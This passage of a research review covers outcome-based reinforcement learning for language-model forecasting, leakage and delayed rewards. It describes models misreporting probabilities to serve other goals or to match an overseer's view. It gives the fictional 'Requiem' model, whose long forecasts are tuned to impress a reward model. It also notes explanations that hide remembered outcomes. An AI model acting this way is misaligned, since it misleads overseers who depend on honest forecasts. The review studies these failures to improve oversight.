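| Mantic, in Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated | Brier | Metaculus score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 |
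| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 52,183 open and 2,000 yes/no | Accuracy plus Brier; Brier alone for yes/no | Better Brier score on open questions than the much larger gpt-oss-120b |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 from Polymarket | Brier | Calibration error fell from 18.5 to 12.8 points |

The 14-billion-parameter model read news headlines from before each forecast date and saw each training question once, in date order. The researchers tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, using the median of seven forecasts for each. Its Brier score of 0.190 was slightly better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, but market prices were more accurate, at 0.151. In a simulation with a one-share bet on every question, the model's forecasts would have earned $52 on an outlay of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%,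 so on close questions the forecasts seem to have captured information missing from the market prices.

*Future-as-Label* provides good evidence that training on outcomes improves forecasts more than repeated sampling does. On the 293 Metaculus questions, taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered its Brier score only to 0.239, while a single forecast from the trained model scored 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

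Mantic's system first collects research on a question. The model then describes several scenarios for when the event might occur, and the system combines them into a probability that it will happen by the deadline. On the Metaculus scale, forecasting 50% on every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The trained model slightly outscored Gemini 3 Pro, then one of Google's leading models. Training added about 7 points with the research and scenario tools but only 3 without them. The test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions ran to December of that year, so the model may have learned about some developments during the test period from its training outcomes.

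OpenForecaster was less impressive on yes/no questions from Metaculus, where gpt-oss-120b did clearly better. Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the model's probabilities for events as late as 2028 were consistent with each other. On one measure, inconsistency fell by 15% on average across ten kinds of check, but it rose by 46% for pairs of a claim and its negation. If a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening, at least one of the two answers misstates its belief. Training with a proper score evidently does not guarantee that a model will report consistent beliefs when developers ask about them in different ways.

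*Do Your Own Research* is the weakest evidence that training improves accuracy. On 265 test questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, negligibly better than the 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and both did worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those where the market probability was between 10% and 90%, but the market still scored 0.189. When the models were shown the market price, their scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215, largely because they moved their forecasts towards it. Training did improve calibration and raised the share of questions the model answered from 79% to nearly 100%. The reward for declining to answer was 0.55, while a truthful forecast earns at least 0.75 on average.

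Training of this kind no longer requires a large project. A public recipe, Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, uses 1,024 questions from prediction markets. It reduced the Brier score of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on later events from 0.205 to 0.153. Always stating the training set's frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.229. Because there were only 256 test questions, the scores fluctuated considerably during training, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

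### AI systems and expert forecasters at the end of 2026

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters, the people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments who serve as the usual human standard. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with systems answering newer questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the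 extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems forecast the same current questions. In spring 2026, it compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead shrank from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026, with the summer lead far too small to distinguish from chance. This parity applies only to the best systems, since four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

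Other results support this. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a competition open to people and AI systems, and AI held five of the top ten places. Those standings were not final, and de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

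Outcome training does not account for all of this progress. Cassi's system searches for evidence and combines forecasts from several models, and Mantic outperformed most professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup before it had fine-tuned any model. But parity with human forecasters makes outcomes more important for oversight. An overseer who suspects that a weaker model is misreporting a probability can ask a better forecaster. Once no person is reliably better than the model, scoring its forecasts against outcomes with a proper scoring rule is one of the few remaining ways to check them.

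### Where the incentive stops

The proof shows that truthful reporting is the best policy for a model that aims to maximize its score, on questions it expects developers to score. A model with a different goal might accept a lower score to achieve it. For example, it could play down a risk it estimated at 70% by reporting 60%, which would lower its expected score by only 0.01.

The score also covers only the stated probability. Bereket and Leskovec point out that calibrated forecasts do not necessarily come with rigorous reasoning about uncertainty, and a forecaster can give a truthful number with a misleading explanation.

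Expectations about scoring matter as well. Suppose a model expects developers to score a share s of its answers against outcomes. It expects an overseer to grade the rest by their squared distance from the overseer's own probability, h. If the model can't tell which answers will get which treatment, its best report is

sp + (1 − s)h.

Suppose a model assigns an event a 70% probability, its overseer assigns 20%, and the forecast is equally likely to be scored against the outcome or the overseer's opinion. The model should then report 45%. If it can tell which scoring method will be used, it does best by reporting 70% when it expects to be scored against the outcome and 20% when it expects to be scored against the overseer's opinion. On a question that it knows will never resolve, the chance of being scored against the outcome, s, is zero, so its best report is the overseer's estimate.

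## Training when the outcome arrives late

Developers can score a forecast only after they know the outcome. The delay hardly matters for a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, but a model that forecasts next year's inflation will get no reward for a year, and its developers may have replaced it by then.

### What the wait costs

Slow events give a model fewer outcomes to learn from. A weather station records a new outcome every day, while a US presidential election, as Lee and colleagues point out, comes once every four years. Developers can compensate a little by asking about many slow events at once. If they ask 500 three-month questions every day, then after three months they will start to receive about 500 outcomes a day. But they learn nothing during those first three months. Each time they change their training method, they also need another three months to find out whether the change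 helped, so they can test only about four changes a year, one after another.

When the outcomes arrive, they apply to answers from an older version of the model. Reinforcement learning is most reliable when the current model would still give those answers. For each word of a stored answer, GRPO divides the word's probability under the current model by its probability under the old one. The standard version limits what the model learns from words whose ratio falls outside 0.8 to 1.2, and after many updates these can be a large share of the words.

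Research on asynchronous training, in which developers keep updating a model while copies of it are still writing answers, gives some idea of how much lag does harm. *DORA* (2026) estimated that a lag of up to three updates would lower the success rate by at most about a third of a percentage point. In *GAC* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model trained with existing methods at a lag of 16 updates was 4 to 5 points less accurate on reasoning tests than one trained on fresh answers, and at 32 updates, ordinary GRPO collapsed. A correction to the algorithm almost closed the gap at 16. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that old answers still contain useful information, and that the harm came mainly from bad answers, when training lowered the probability of words that the current model had already become unlikely to write.

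Developers of such systems often cap the lag, one of the remedies that *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) lists. Developers who wait for real events can't do that without also limiting how far ahead the model forecasts. If they update a model once a day, they will have updated it about 90 times before the outcome of a three-month forecast arrives. Small updates would do less damage than large ones, but 90 is well beyond the lag at which ordinary GRPO collapsed.

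All this pushes developers towards questions that resolve soon. *FutureWorld* trains only on questions that should resolve the next day. The danger is that a model learns to forecast carefully over the time horizons its developers score but not over others.

### The Requiem example

Arun's proposal *Recursive forecasting*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, illustrates this danger with a fictional model called Requiem. In the story, set in 2032, Requiem's one-week and two-week forecasts are extremely well calibrated, and its one-month forecasts are better than those of the best human superforecasters. On 7 August, a user asks it about the presidential election on 7 November.

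The answer comes with more polished and persuasive reasoning than Requiem's short-range forecasts, which tend to be dry and hedged. But over the following weeks, events don't unfold as that reasoning predicted, even on intermediate questions that Requiem's record suggests it should have got right. By October the user has noticed the same pattern in several long-range forecasts. They look more like answers designed to impress readers than like the mistakes of a model at the limit of its ability.

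Requiem's training explains the difference. For events that resolved within about a month, its reward depended on the outcome. For longer forecasts, a reward model graded the answer immediately, so Requiem learned to make those forecasts look good. Questions usually include a deadline, so a model can easily distinguish the two cases. Users can't detect this fault from Requiem's excellent short-range record.

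The example depends on that second kind of grading. If developers had rewarded Requiem for outcomes alone, it would have had no incentive to make long forecasts impressive, though it might still have been bad at them. The combination is realistic because general-purpose models also receive a lot of training on immediate ratings.

There are five main ways to cope with the wait. Some use real outcomes more efficiently, and others replace them with something that arrives sooner.

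| Method | Wait before the reward | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Backtesting | None | An outcome already on record |
| Live training | Until the event resolves | A new outcome |
| Several dated forecasts of one event | None in a backtest, otherwise until the event resolves | One outcome for all the forecasts |
| Recursive forecasting | Until the model's next forecast | The next forecast, and the outcome at the last step |
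| Simulated consequences | None | A simulator, usually with a person or model rating the result |

### Backtesting on events after the training cutoff

Backtesting means asking a model to forecast events that have already happened but that it should not know about. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on imports from India before 1 March 2026. The predictor may read news only up to the forecast date, 15 January 2026, while the resolver uses later news to determine the outcome.

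Because developers already have the outcome, they can reward a forecast as soon as the model makes it, so no forecast is out of date by the time it is rewarded. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues prepared every question and outcome before training began. The training forecasts were dated from 1 July 2024 to 30 January 2025, and the model trained on all seven months in a single run. The researchers wrote each question using only a news collection frozen at the forecast date. They excluded articles with missing or ambiguous dates and discarded questions that the resolver could not settle with high confidence.

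The training cutoff limits how early developers can set a forecast date. Suppose a model's training text ends 12 months ago. Developers can ask one-month questions as of any date in the first 11 months after the cutoff, but nine-month questions only as of dates in the first three. They can't score a forecast more than 12 months ahead. Choosing a date before the cutoff wouldn't help, because the model would already have read about events up to the cutoff, and the real forecast would still start there.

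Lee and colleagues note that an older model has a longer period of usable events. But it is usually a weaker forecaster and lacks recent background knowledge. They suggest also using some events from before the cutoff, choosing facts that models remember poorly, such as how two items compared on some measure. They also suggest mixing in invented events, so that a model has to rely on the evidence it is given instead of its memory.

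A backtest could have helped with Requiem. If its training text had ended a year earlier, its developers could have scored three-month forecasts against real outcomes, including forecasts of other elections. The longest forecasts they could score would have gone from one month to somewhat under a year, but longer forecasts would still have had the same problem. Backtests also require keeping later information away from the model, which is difficult in practice.

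### Live training in FutureWorld

Live training avoids that difficulty because the outcome hasn't happened yet when the model answers. FutureWorld, released in April 2026, does this daily. It collects possible events from 72 websites and turns them into yes/no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes unsuitable questions, leaving about 2,047 a day. The system then groups similar questions and keeps 500, spread across subjects.

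At 20:00 each day, the model receives questions that should resolve the following day. It makes four attempts at each, searching the web at least once per attempt before it gives a probability. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, rewards the stored attempts with the negative Brier score and replays them to update the model. An attempt without a valid probability earns −1, the lowest possible reward. The update trains the model on the searches it chose to make, but not on the text the search tool returned, because the model did not write it.

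The researchers trained three small open-weight models, with three to eight billion parameters, for eight days. They then tested the original and eight daily versions of each model on the same 500 questions, all on the same day. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, Brier scores improved and calibration error gradually fell. The trained models did better in most subject areas. They also improved on a separate test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not seen in training, and on some days they beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search. That test has at most 50 questions a day, so a win on one day is weak evidence that a model is better.

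These results show that a delayed reward can train a model in practice, at least when the delay is one day. How the models improved is less clear. FutureWorld does not block prediction markets or betting odds, so part of the gain may come from learning to find and repeat those numbers. A model that does this would not give an overseer its own estimate.

Even with such a short delay, the system could not retrieve an outcome on schedule for 35.65% of questions over five days of observation. Some websites published late, and some events were postponed or cancelled. The system discards these questions after one failed attempt, although many outcomes would have appeared a day or two later. At that rate, only about 320 of the 500 daily questions produce a reward, and the discarded ones may differ from the rest. For their separate daily test, the researchers waited two days instead of one, which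 increased the share of questions they could score.

Checking again later would keep many of these questions usable, but the stored attempts would be older by then. Developers could instead store the question with the documents available at the time, then ask the current model once the outcome is known. This turns a live question into a backtest with a reliable record of what the model could have read. It works only while the current model has not learned the outcome from newer training data, and it does not train the model to choose its own searches.

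### Several forecasts of one event

One outcome can be used to reward several forecasts, even if it takes months to arrive. Suppose the model gives the challenger in a mayoral election a 55% chance three months before the vote, 70% one month before and 90% in the final week. If the challenger wins, the Brier losses are about 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. Each score is proper, because the best report on each date is the probability that the evidence supports on that date. But all three scores depend on the same result and would all be worse if the challenger lost, so they provide less information than scores from three different elections would.

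In October 2026, Ye, Zhang and colleagues tested this approach in *ALPHABET*. They had a model forecast 1,028 resolved Polymarket events, each on several dates, which gave 3,965 forecasting tasks. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, came out in July 2025, before any of the forecast dates. On each date it could search a collection of news articles published up to then, read them in full and run calculations. It gave a probability for each possible answer. This was a backtest, so the researchers already had the outcomes.

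For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same 1,028 events with only one date for each. Both copies made the same number of attempts in each training step. The researchers then tested both copies on Forecast-Dojo, a set of 797 forecasts of 230 later events, and on 343 questions from another test, FutureX. The Brier score here adds the squared errors for all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2.

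| Model | Accuracy, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 22.9% | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Trained on several dates, with notes carried forward | 49.3% | 0.630 | 0.545 |
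| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Training on several dates clearly helped on Forecast-Dojo, though the difference on FutureX is small enough to be chance. The benefit over training on one date was largest for early forecasts. The Brier score improved by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event closed, but by only 0.017 in the last three days. This is encouraging for long horizons, where developers have the fewest outcomes. The experiment shows that developers can get more from a fixed set of outcomes. It does not show that repeated forecasts are as good as new outcomes, because the researchers did not compare four forecasts of one event with single forecasts of four events.

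Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next did not help. The training algorithm rewarded each forecast separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that improved a later forecast.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether training had improved the model's searches or its probabilities. They gave different models the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after training. The articles found after training improved each model's Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities. The probabilities also depended on the reward formula. Restoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation worsened the Brier score from 0.673 to 0.763, partly because the model gave more invalid answers.

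The median horizon in training was eight days. Repeated forecasts help developers make better use of the long-running events they have, but those events still have to resolve.

### Recursive forecasting

The Redwood proposal aims to extend training to longer-range forecasts by rewarding them before the event resolves. The model predicts what it will say at the next step, and developers score that prediction when the next step arrives. They score only the last forecast against the actual outcome. The table applies this method to Requiem's election, using invented probabilities that a particular candidate will win.

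| Date | What the model predicts | Forecast | What the developers compare it with | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What it will say on 7 September about its 7 October forecast | 60% | The September answer, 66% | 0.06² = 0.0036 |
| 7 September | Its 7 October forecast | 66% | The October answer, 74% | 0.08² = 0.0064 |
| 7 October | Whether the candidate will win | 74% | The result on 7 November, a win | 0.26² = 0.0676 |

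Each reward arrives about a month after the answer. If Requiem cares only about rewards it will receive soon, it now has a reason to be accurate in August. Arun calls such a model a myopic fitness-seeker.

The argument that this produces honest forecasts works backwards from the election. In October, the model's best report is the candidate's actual chance of winning, because the Brier score is proper. In September, its best report is the average of the answers it might give in October. Suppose it thinks a debate is equally likely to leave the candidate with an 80% or a 50% chance of winning. The average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 65%, which is also the candidate's overall chance of winning. Predicting a truthful future forecast therefore gives the same answer as forecasting the event, and the same reasoning extends back to August.

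Intermediate forecasts can also be less noisy than outcomes. In the debate example, the September forecast is compared with 0.8 or 0.5 instead of 1 or 0. The variance of this label is 0.0225, about a tenth of the outcome's variance of 0.2275. Lee and colleagues made a similar argument for training on later market prices. In their simulations, an intermediate price was sometimes a better label than the outcome with a moderate number of similar events. With enough similar events, the outcome was better, because its noise averaged out while errors in the market's estimates remained.

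The proposal closely resembles temporal difference learning, an established method for training a system to estimate future reward. The update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the current estimate, V(s′) is the estimate at the next step, r is any reward received between them, γ is the discount on later rewards and α is the learning rate. For the election, s is 7 August and s′ is 7 September. The event gives no reward between these dates, so r = 0, and there is no discounting, so γ = 1. If α is 0.5, the August estimate moves from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.5 × (0.66 − 0.60) = 0.63.

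Temporal difference learning mainly improves a system's ability to estimate, whereas recursive forecasting is meant to get good answers from a model that can already forecast but has no incentive to try. In principle, recursive forecasting could work before any further training, provided the model believes its developers will score it as promised. If the model suspects it is in a test with no real reward, it may go back to giving answers that look good.

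Arun also notes that Requiem's behaviour could have another cause, such as a desire to please its user rather than to get reward. Recursive forecasting would not help with that. The user in the example couldn't tell from the August answer alone which of the two was the cause.

#### How bias builds up along the chain

A model may have a preference that affects every step. Suppose it likes to give high probabilities, and that reporting p gives it a benefit of bp on top of its expected reward. Let m be the average answer it expects to give at the next step. With the Brier score, it maximises

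−(p − m)² + bp,

which gives p = m + b/2. Each forecast is therefore b/2 higher than the one it predicts. If b = 0.04, the shift is 2 percentage points per step, or 6 points over the three forecasts of the election. A chain of 12 monthly forecasts would add 24 points. The bias grows linearly.

With the log score, the model maximises

m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p) + bp,

which gives p = m + bp(1 − p). For small b, each step multiplies the odds by about e^b, so a small probability grows exponentially. This may sound worse, but for the same b each step is smaller. The shift is at most b/4, compared with b/2 under the Brier score. With b = 0.04 and 12 steps, a 1% chance becomes about 1.6% under the log score and 25% under the Brier score. Developers could reduce either shift by making the forecasting reward larger relative to the model's preference.

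Some errors enter the chain only once. For example, if the model can't forecast elections well, a longer chain won't necessarily make its forecast worse. Arun also expects training to correct bias that repeats, because each biased forecast misses the next one and earns less reward. But a bias of 2 percentage points adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier loss at each step, so training could need many questions to correct it.

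Without the final outcome, the model could report any number, as long as its later answers agreed. Developers must therefore keep control of the reward until the event resolves, and the scheme is vulnerable if a model can tamper with the result or if its forecast affects the event. Arun supports the proposal with an argument but no experiment, so it is uncertain whether real models would respond as the theory predicts.

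### Simulated consequences

Recursive forecasting still requires waiting for one real event. RLHS, which Liang and colleagues introduced in January 2025, avoids the wait by showing raters a simulated outcome of the chatbot's advice.

In the main experiment, the chatbot helps a customer choose between three products, such as televisions. It can see each product's price and eight features, though some features are unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, plays the customer and decides what to buy. It then finds out whether the product meets the requirement and compares the service with that of another chatbot. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice and used 10,000 of them for training.

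A separate score measures the actual value of the advice. A purchase that fails the requirement scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

After training on immediate ratings, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the value of its advice was −0.71. Training on ratings given after the simulated purchase lowered the average rating to 0.41 and raised the value to 0.18. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, the value was still positive, at 0.12, so the method worked without a very capable simulator in this setting.

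Two hundred people also tested the chatbots. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about the products and decided what to buy. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and their choices were used to calculate the regret rate.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the simulated outcome |
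|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in honesty, and that the advantage of RLHS did not come only from using a language model as the rater. In a separate check with ten scenarios, the simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority of people every time, and its purchases matched theirs in 95% of cases. But the participants were not spending their own money, and the researchers' product records determined every outcome.

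Those records make simulation unusually easy, because the simulator only has to look up whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can help, because developers can hide the conversation from it. The chatbot then can't improve the simulated outcome by misleading the simulator, the way it can improve an immediate rating by misleading the customer. They also prove that as the simulation covers more time, ratings get closer to those of a rater who sees all the consequences. The proof applies to simulations that stop too early, not to inaccurate ones.

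The simulator's accuracy matters much more for a forecast. If a candidate wins in 60% of simulations but the true chance is 70%, a proper score will train the model to report 60%. Hiding the forecast from the simulator doesn't correct that error. A simulation can make a rater consider consequences they would have overlooked, but it can't show how an election or a drug trial will turn out. RLHS therefore addresses Requiem's habit of impressing people, but only where the simulator already contains enough information to expose it.

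The reward also depends on which consequences the simulation reveals. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two products had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with RLHS said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it. In hindsight, the customer would learn that the racks were adjustable, but not that a suitable dishwasher was available for $180 less.

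## Keeping the outcome out of the model's view

Leakage occurs when the outcome reaches the model before it answers. Most research treats leakage as a measurement problem because it inflates a forecaster's score. In training, it does further harm by changing what the reward encourages. Suppose a model has already read that the challenger won a mayoral election. Its best estimate of the challenger's chances is 100%, and if its developers asked for reasons, it will probably support that number with an argument about local polls. Training then rewards the model for presenting something it remembers as something it worked out.

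Leakage also removes the reason to wait for the outcome, because once newspapers have reported it, a model that only repeats what people believe can earn the full reward.

### Outcomes the model has already learned

The simplest way for an outcome to reach the model is through its weights, which store what it learned in training. Developers try to prevent this by asking only about events after the training cutoff, but published cutoffs are approximate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it reported no meeting. When they told it before asking that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This suggests but doesn't prove that its training data ran past the official cutoff, since newspapers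 were already discussing in October a possible visit, and the model may have guessed.

A model's official cutoff date can also be too late. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the public training text of OLMo-2, an open model, for US Federal Reserve documents. The latest one they found was dated 2 November 2022, a year before the official cutoff.

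A model's release date is a safer limit, because its weights don't change afterwards. Qwen3's developers published no training cutoff, and the model gave inconsistent dates, so Chandak and colleagues tested it only on events after its release in April 2025. But their training questions go back to January 2024, and Qwen3's original training data may have included some of those outcomes.

If models could ignore what they know when told to, developers could train them on decades of past events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these questions, 201 resolved before every model's cutoff and 276 after. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. A model that could do so should score about equally well on both sets, as people did. Early community forecasts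 had a Brier score of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones.

The models did much better on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models memorize them well. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text covered the last quarter of 2024, but GPT-5.1's did not. On the same questions from those months, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two were about equally accurate on events that neither could have read about.

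Reading the models' explanations did not expose the problem. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, over 98% of the explanations contained no reference to anything after the date in the instruction, yet the advantage on older questions remained. Models trained to reason made the fewest such references but kept a larger advantage than the others, 0.097 compared with 0.067. One model, asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, used past wars to suggest a rough starting point of 10 to 20%. It then answered 4%, and there was no ceasefire. The model might have had good reasons to go lower, but an overseer can't tell from the explanation whether it did.

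### Search results and edited pages

A model that hasn't learned the outcome may still find it by searching. Many backtests rely on search engines' date filters to prevent this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, collecting roughly 100 pages for each. They set the filter to the day each question opened, then had a language model check every page for later information. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

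Much of this leakage comes from pages that change after publication. One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google's filtered results included a 2017 missile database that its editors had updated through 2023, and a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. The dates shown on pages can also be unreliable. One page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. For a question about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search found a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

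Leaks made the forecasts much more accurate. On 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it. The same model judged which pages leaked, so it may have missed some leaks in both roles, but people who graded 134 of the pages mostly agreed with its judgments.

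*ForecastGym* (2026) reports leaks in date-filtered results from every search provider it covered. With results from one of them, a Gemini model reached a Brier score of 0.080, far better than prediction markets achieved on live questions. Developers should suspect a leak when a backtest score is that good.

Removing updated pages doesn't entirely solve the problem, because search engines rank old pages using later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, and articles about US politics ranked high. Few people would have connected that date with politics before the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

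### Questions that give away the answer

Question writers who already know the outcome can reveal it in the question. In the OpenForesight pipeline, over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the exact answer, although they had told the question-writing model to avoid this. For example, a background note on the Ukrainian question might have mentioned "Svyrydenko's new cabinet". Automatic rewriting and rejection removed about 90% of these cases, and a search for the exact answer caught the rest, but both steps could miss a hint such as "the former economy minister". Leaks probably explain why training on the unfiltered questions made the model a worse forecaster.

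A question can leak its answer merely by appearing in a backtest. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model that encounters this question in a 2025 backtest can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not have been established yet. Similarly, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can appear among questions settled by 2024 only if the answer is yes. The researchers found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the backtest. That rules out most questions with distant deadlines, which developers already have too few of.

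Excessive detail in a question can also reveal the outcome. One question in a dataset generated from news was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. The dataset contained so many such clues that even weak classifiers answered over 80% of its yes/no questions correctly.

Training on one question can leak the answer to another. Suppose developers reward a model for naming the winner of an election and later ask it, as of an earlier date, who will win the party primaries. The model has already learned which candidate reached the election. Asking the questions in date order prevents this but shortens the forecasting horizon. By the time the model reaches a question that resolves in November, it has learned from outcomes up to October, so a nine-month forecast becomes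 closer to a one-month forecast. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order, but they tested on later events that neither version had trained on, so their result is little evidence of how much hindsight the model used during training.

### Market prices

A prediction market's price reveals what traders believe but not the outcome. If they give the challenger a 65% chance, a model that finds this number still doesn't know who will win. The reward still depends on a fact that nobody knows, and the best report is still the model's actual probability.

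The market price is often more accurate than any forecast the model could work out itself. In *ForecastGym*, no model beat the market, and neither did the average of several models. In a trading test, Gemini closed about half the gap between its forecasts and the market's, which improved its Brier score by 0.018 but still left it 0.010 worse than the market's. A model that adopts the price may be honest, since a sensible forecaster who sees 65% on an active market will usually come to believe something close to it. But an overseer who wants an independent opinion then gets the market's instead.

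Prices can enter the training text too. Paleka and colleagues mention a question about AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad that people had been betting on and discussing since May 2023. They propose showing every forecaster the price and measuring how far it improves on it. With price c, forecast q and outcome y, this improvement is

(c − y)² − (q − y)².

A copied price scores exactly zero, so the formula works well for comparing forecasters. It wouldn't discourage copying in GRPO, though, because the first term is the same for every answer to a question and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Developers who want a model's own estimate have to block its access to the markets or choose questions that nobody has bet on.

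### How much leakage changes a forecast

Some leaked facts decide a forecast and others have no effect on it. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured this by splitting a model's explanation into separate claims and finding the earliest date on which each could have been public. They also estimated each claim's influence φ, the average change in the prediction's score when they added the claim to different selections of the other claims. With ℓ = 1 for a leaked claim and 0 for any other, the leakage rate is

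Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|.

Suppose an explanation contains three claims with influences of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, and only the 0.40 claim is leaked. One third of the claims are leaked, but the leakage rate is 0.40/0.50 = 80%.

The researchers applied this to 1,942 questions that had resolved before the cutoffs of three models. The table gives the leakage rates.

| Set-up | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
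|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction, no search | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Date-filtered search, with a check of every claim | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Date-filtered search raised the leakage rate by a factor of 2.5 to 4.7. On another 827 questions, which resolved after all the cutoffs, the rate was below 1% without search but 17 to 19% with it, so the search results must have supplied nearly all of those leaks. TimeSPEC, the system in the last row, searches again when it finds a leaked claim and bases its final forecast only on claims that passed the check.

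The check reduced accuracy only slightly on these questions, but its effect varied greatly across three specialised tasks. In one, Qwen3.5-35B ranked groups of five US companies by their stock returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, just before the pandemic. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Date-filtered search scored 0.724 with a leakage rate of 73%, while TimeSPEC scored 0.613. For US Supreme Court cases, the score fell only from 0.835 to 0.818, presumably because earlier rulings contain most of the useful evidence. A large drop with TimeSPEC therefore suggests that much of the earlier score came from hindsight. But this method detects only leaks that appear in the explanation. Given how clean the explanations in Li and colleagues' experiment looked, a low leakage rate can't prove that a model didn't use what it remembered.

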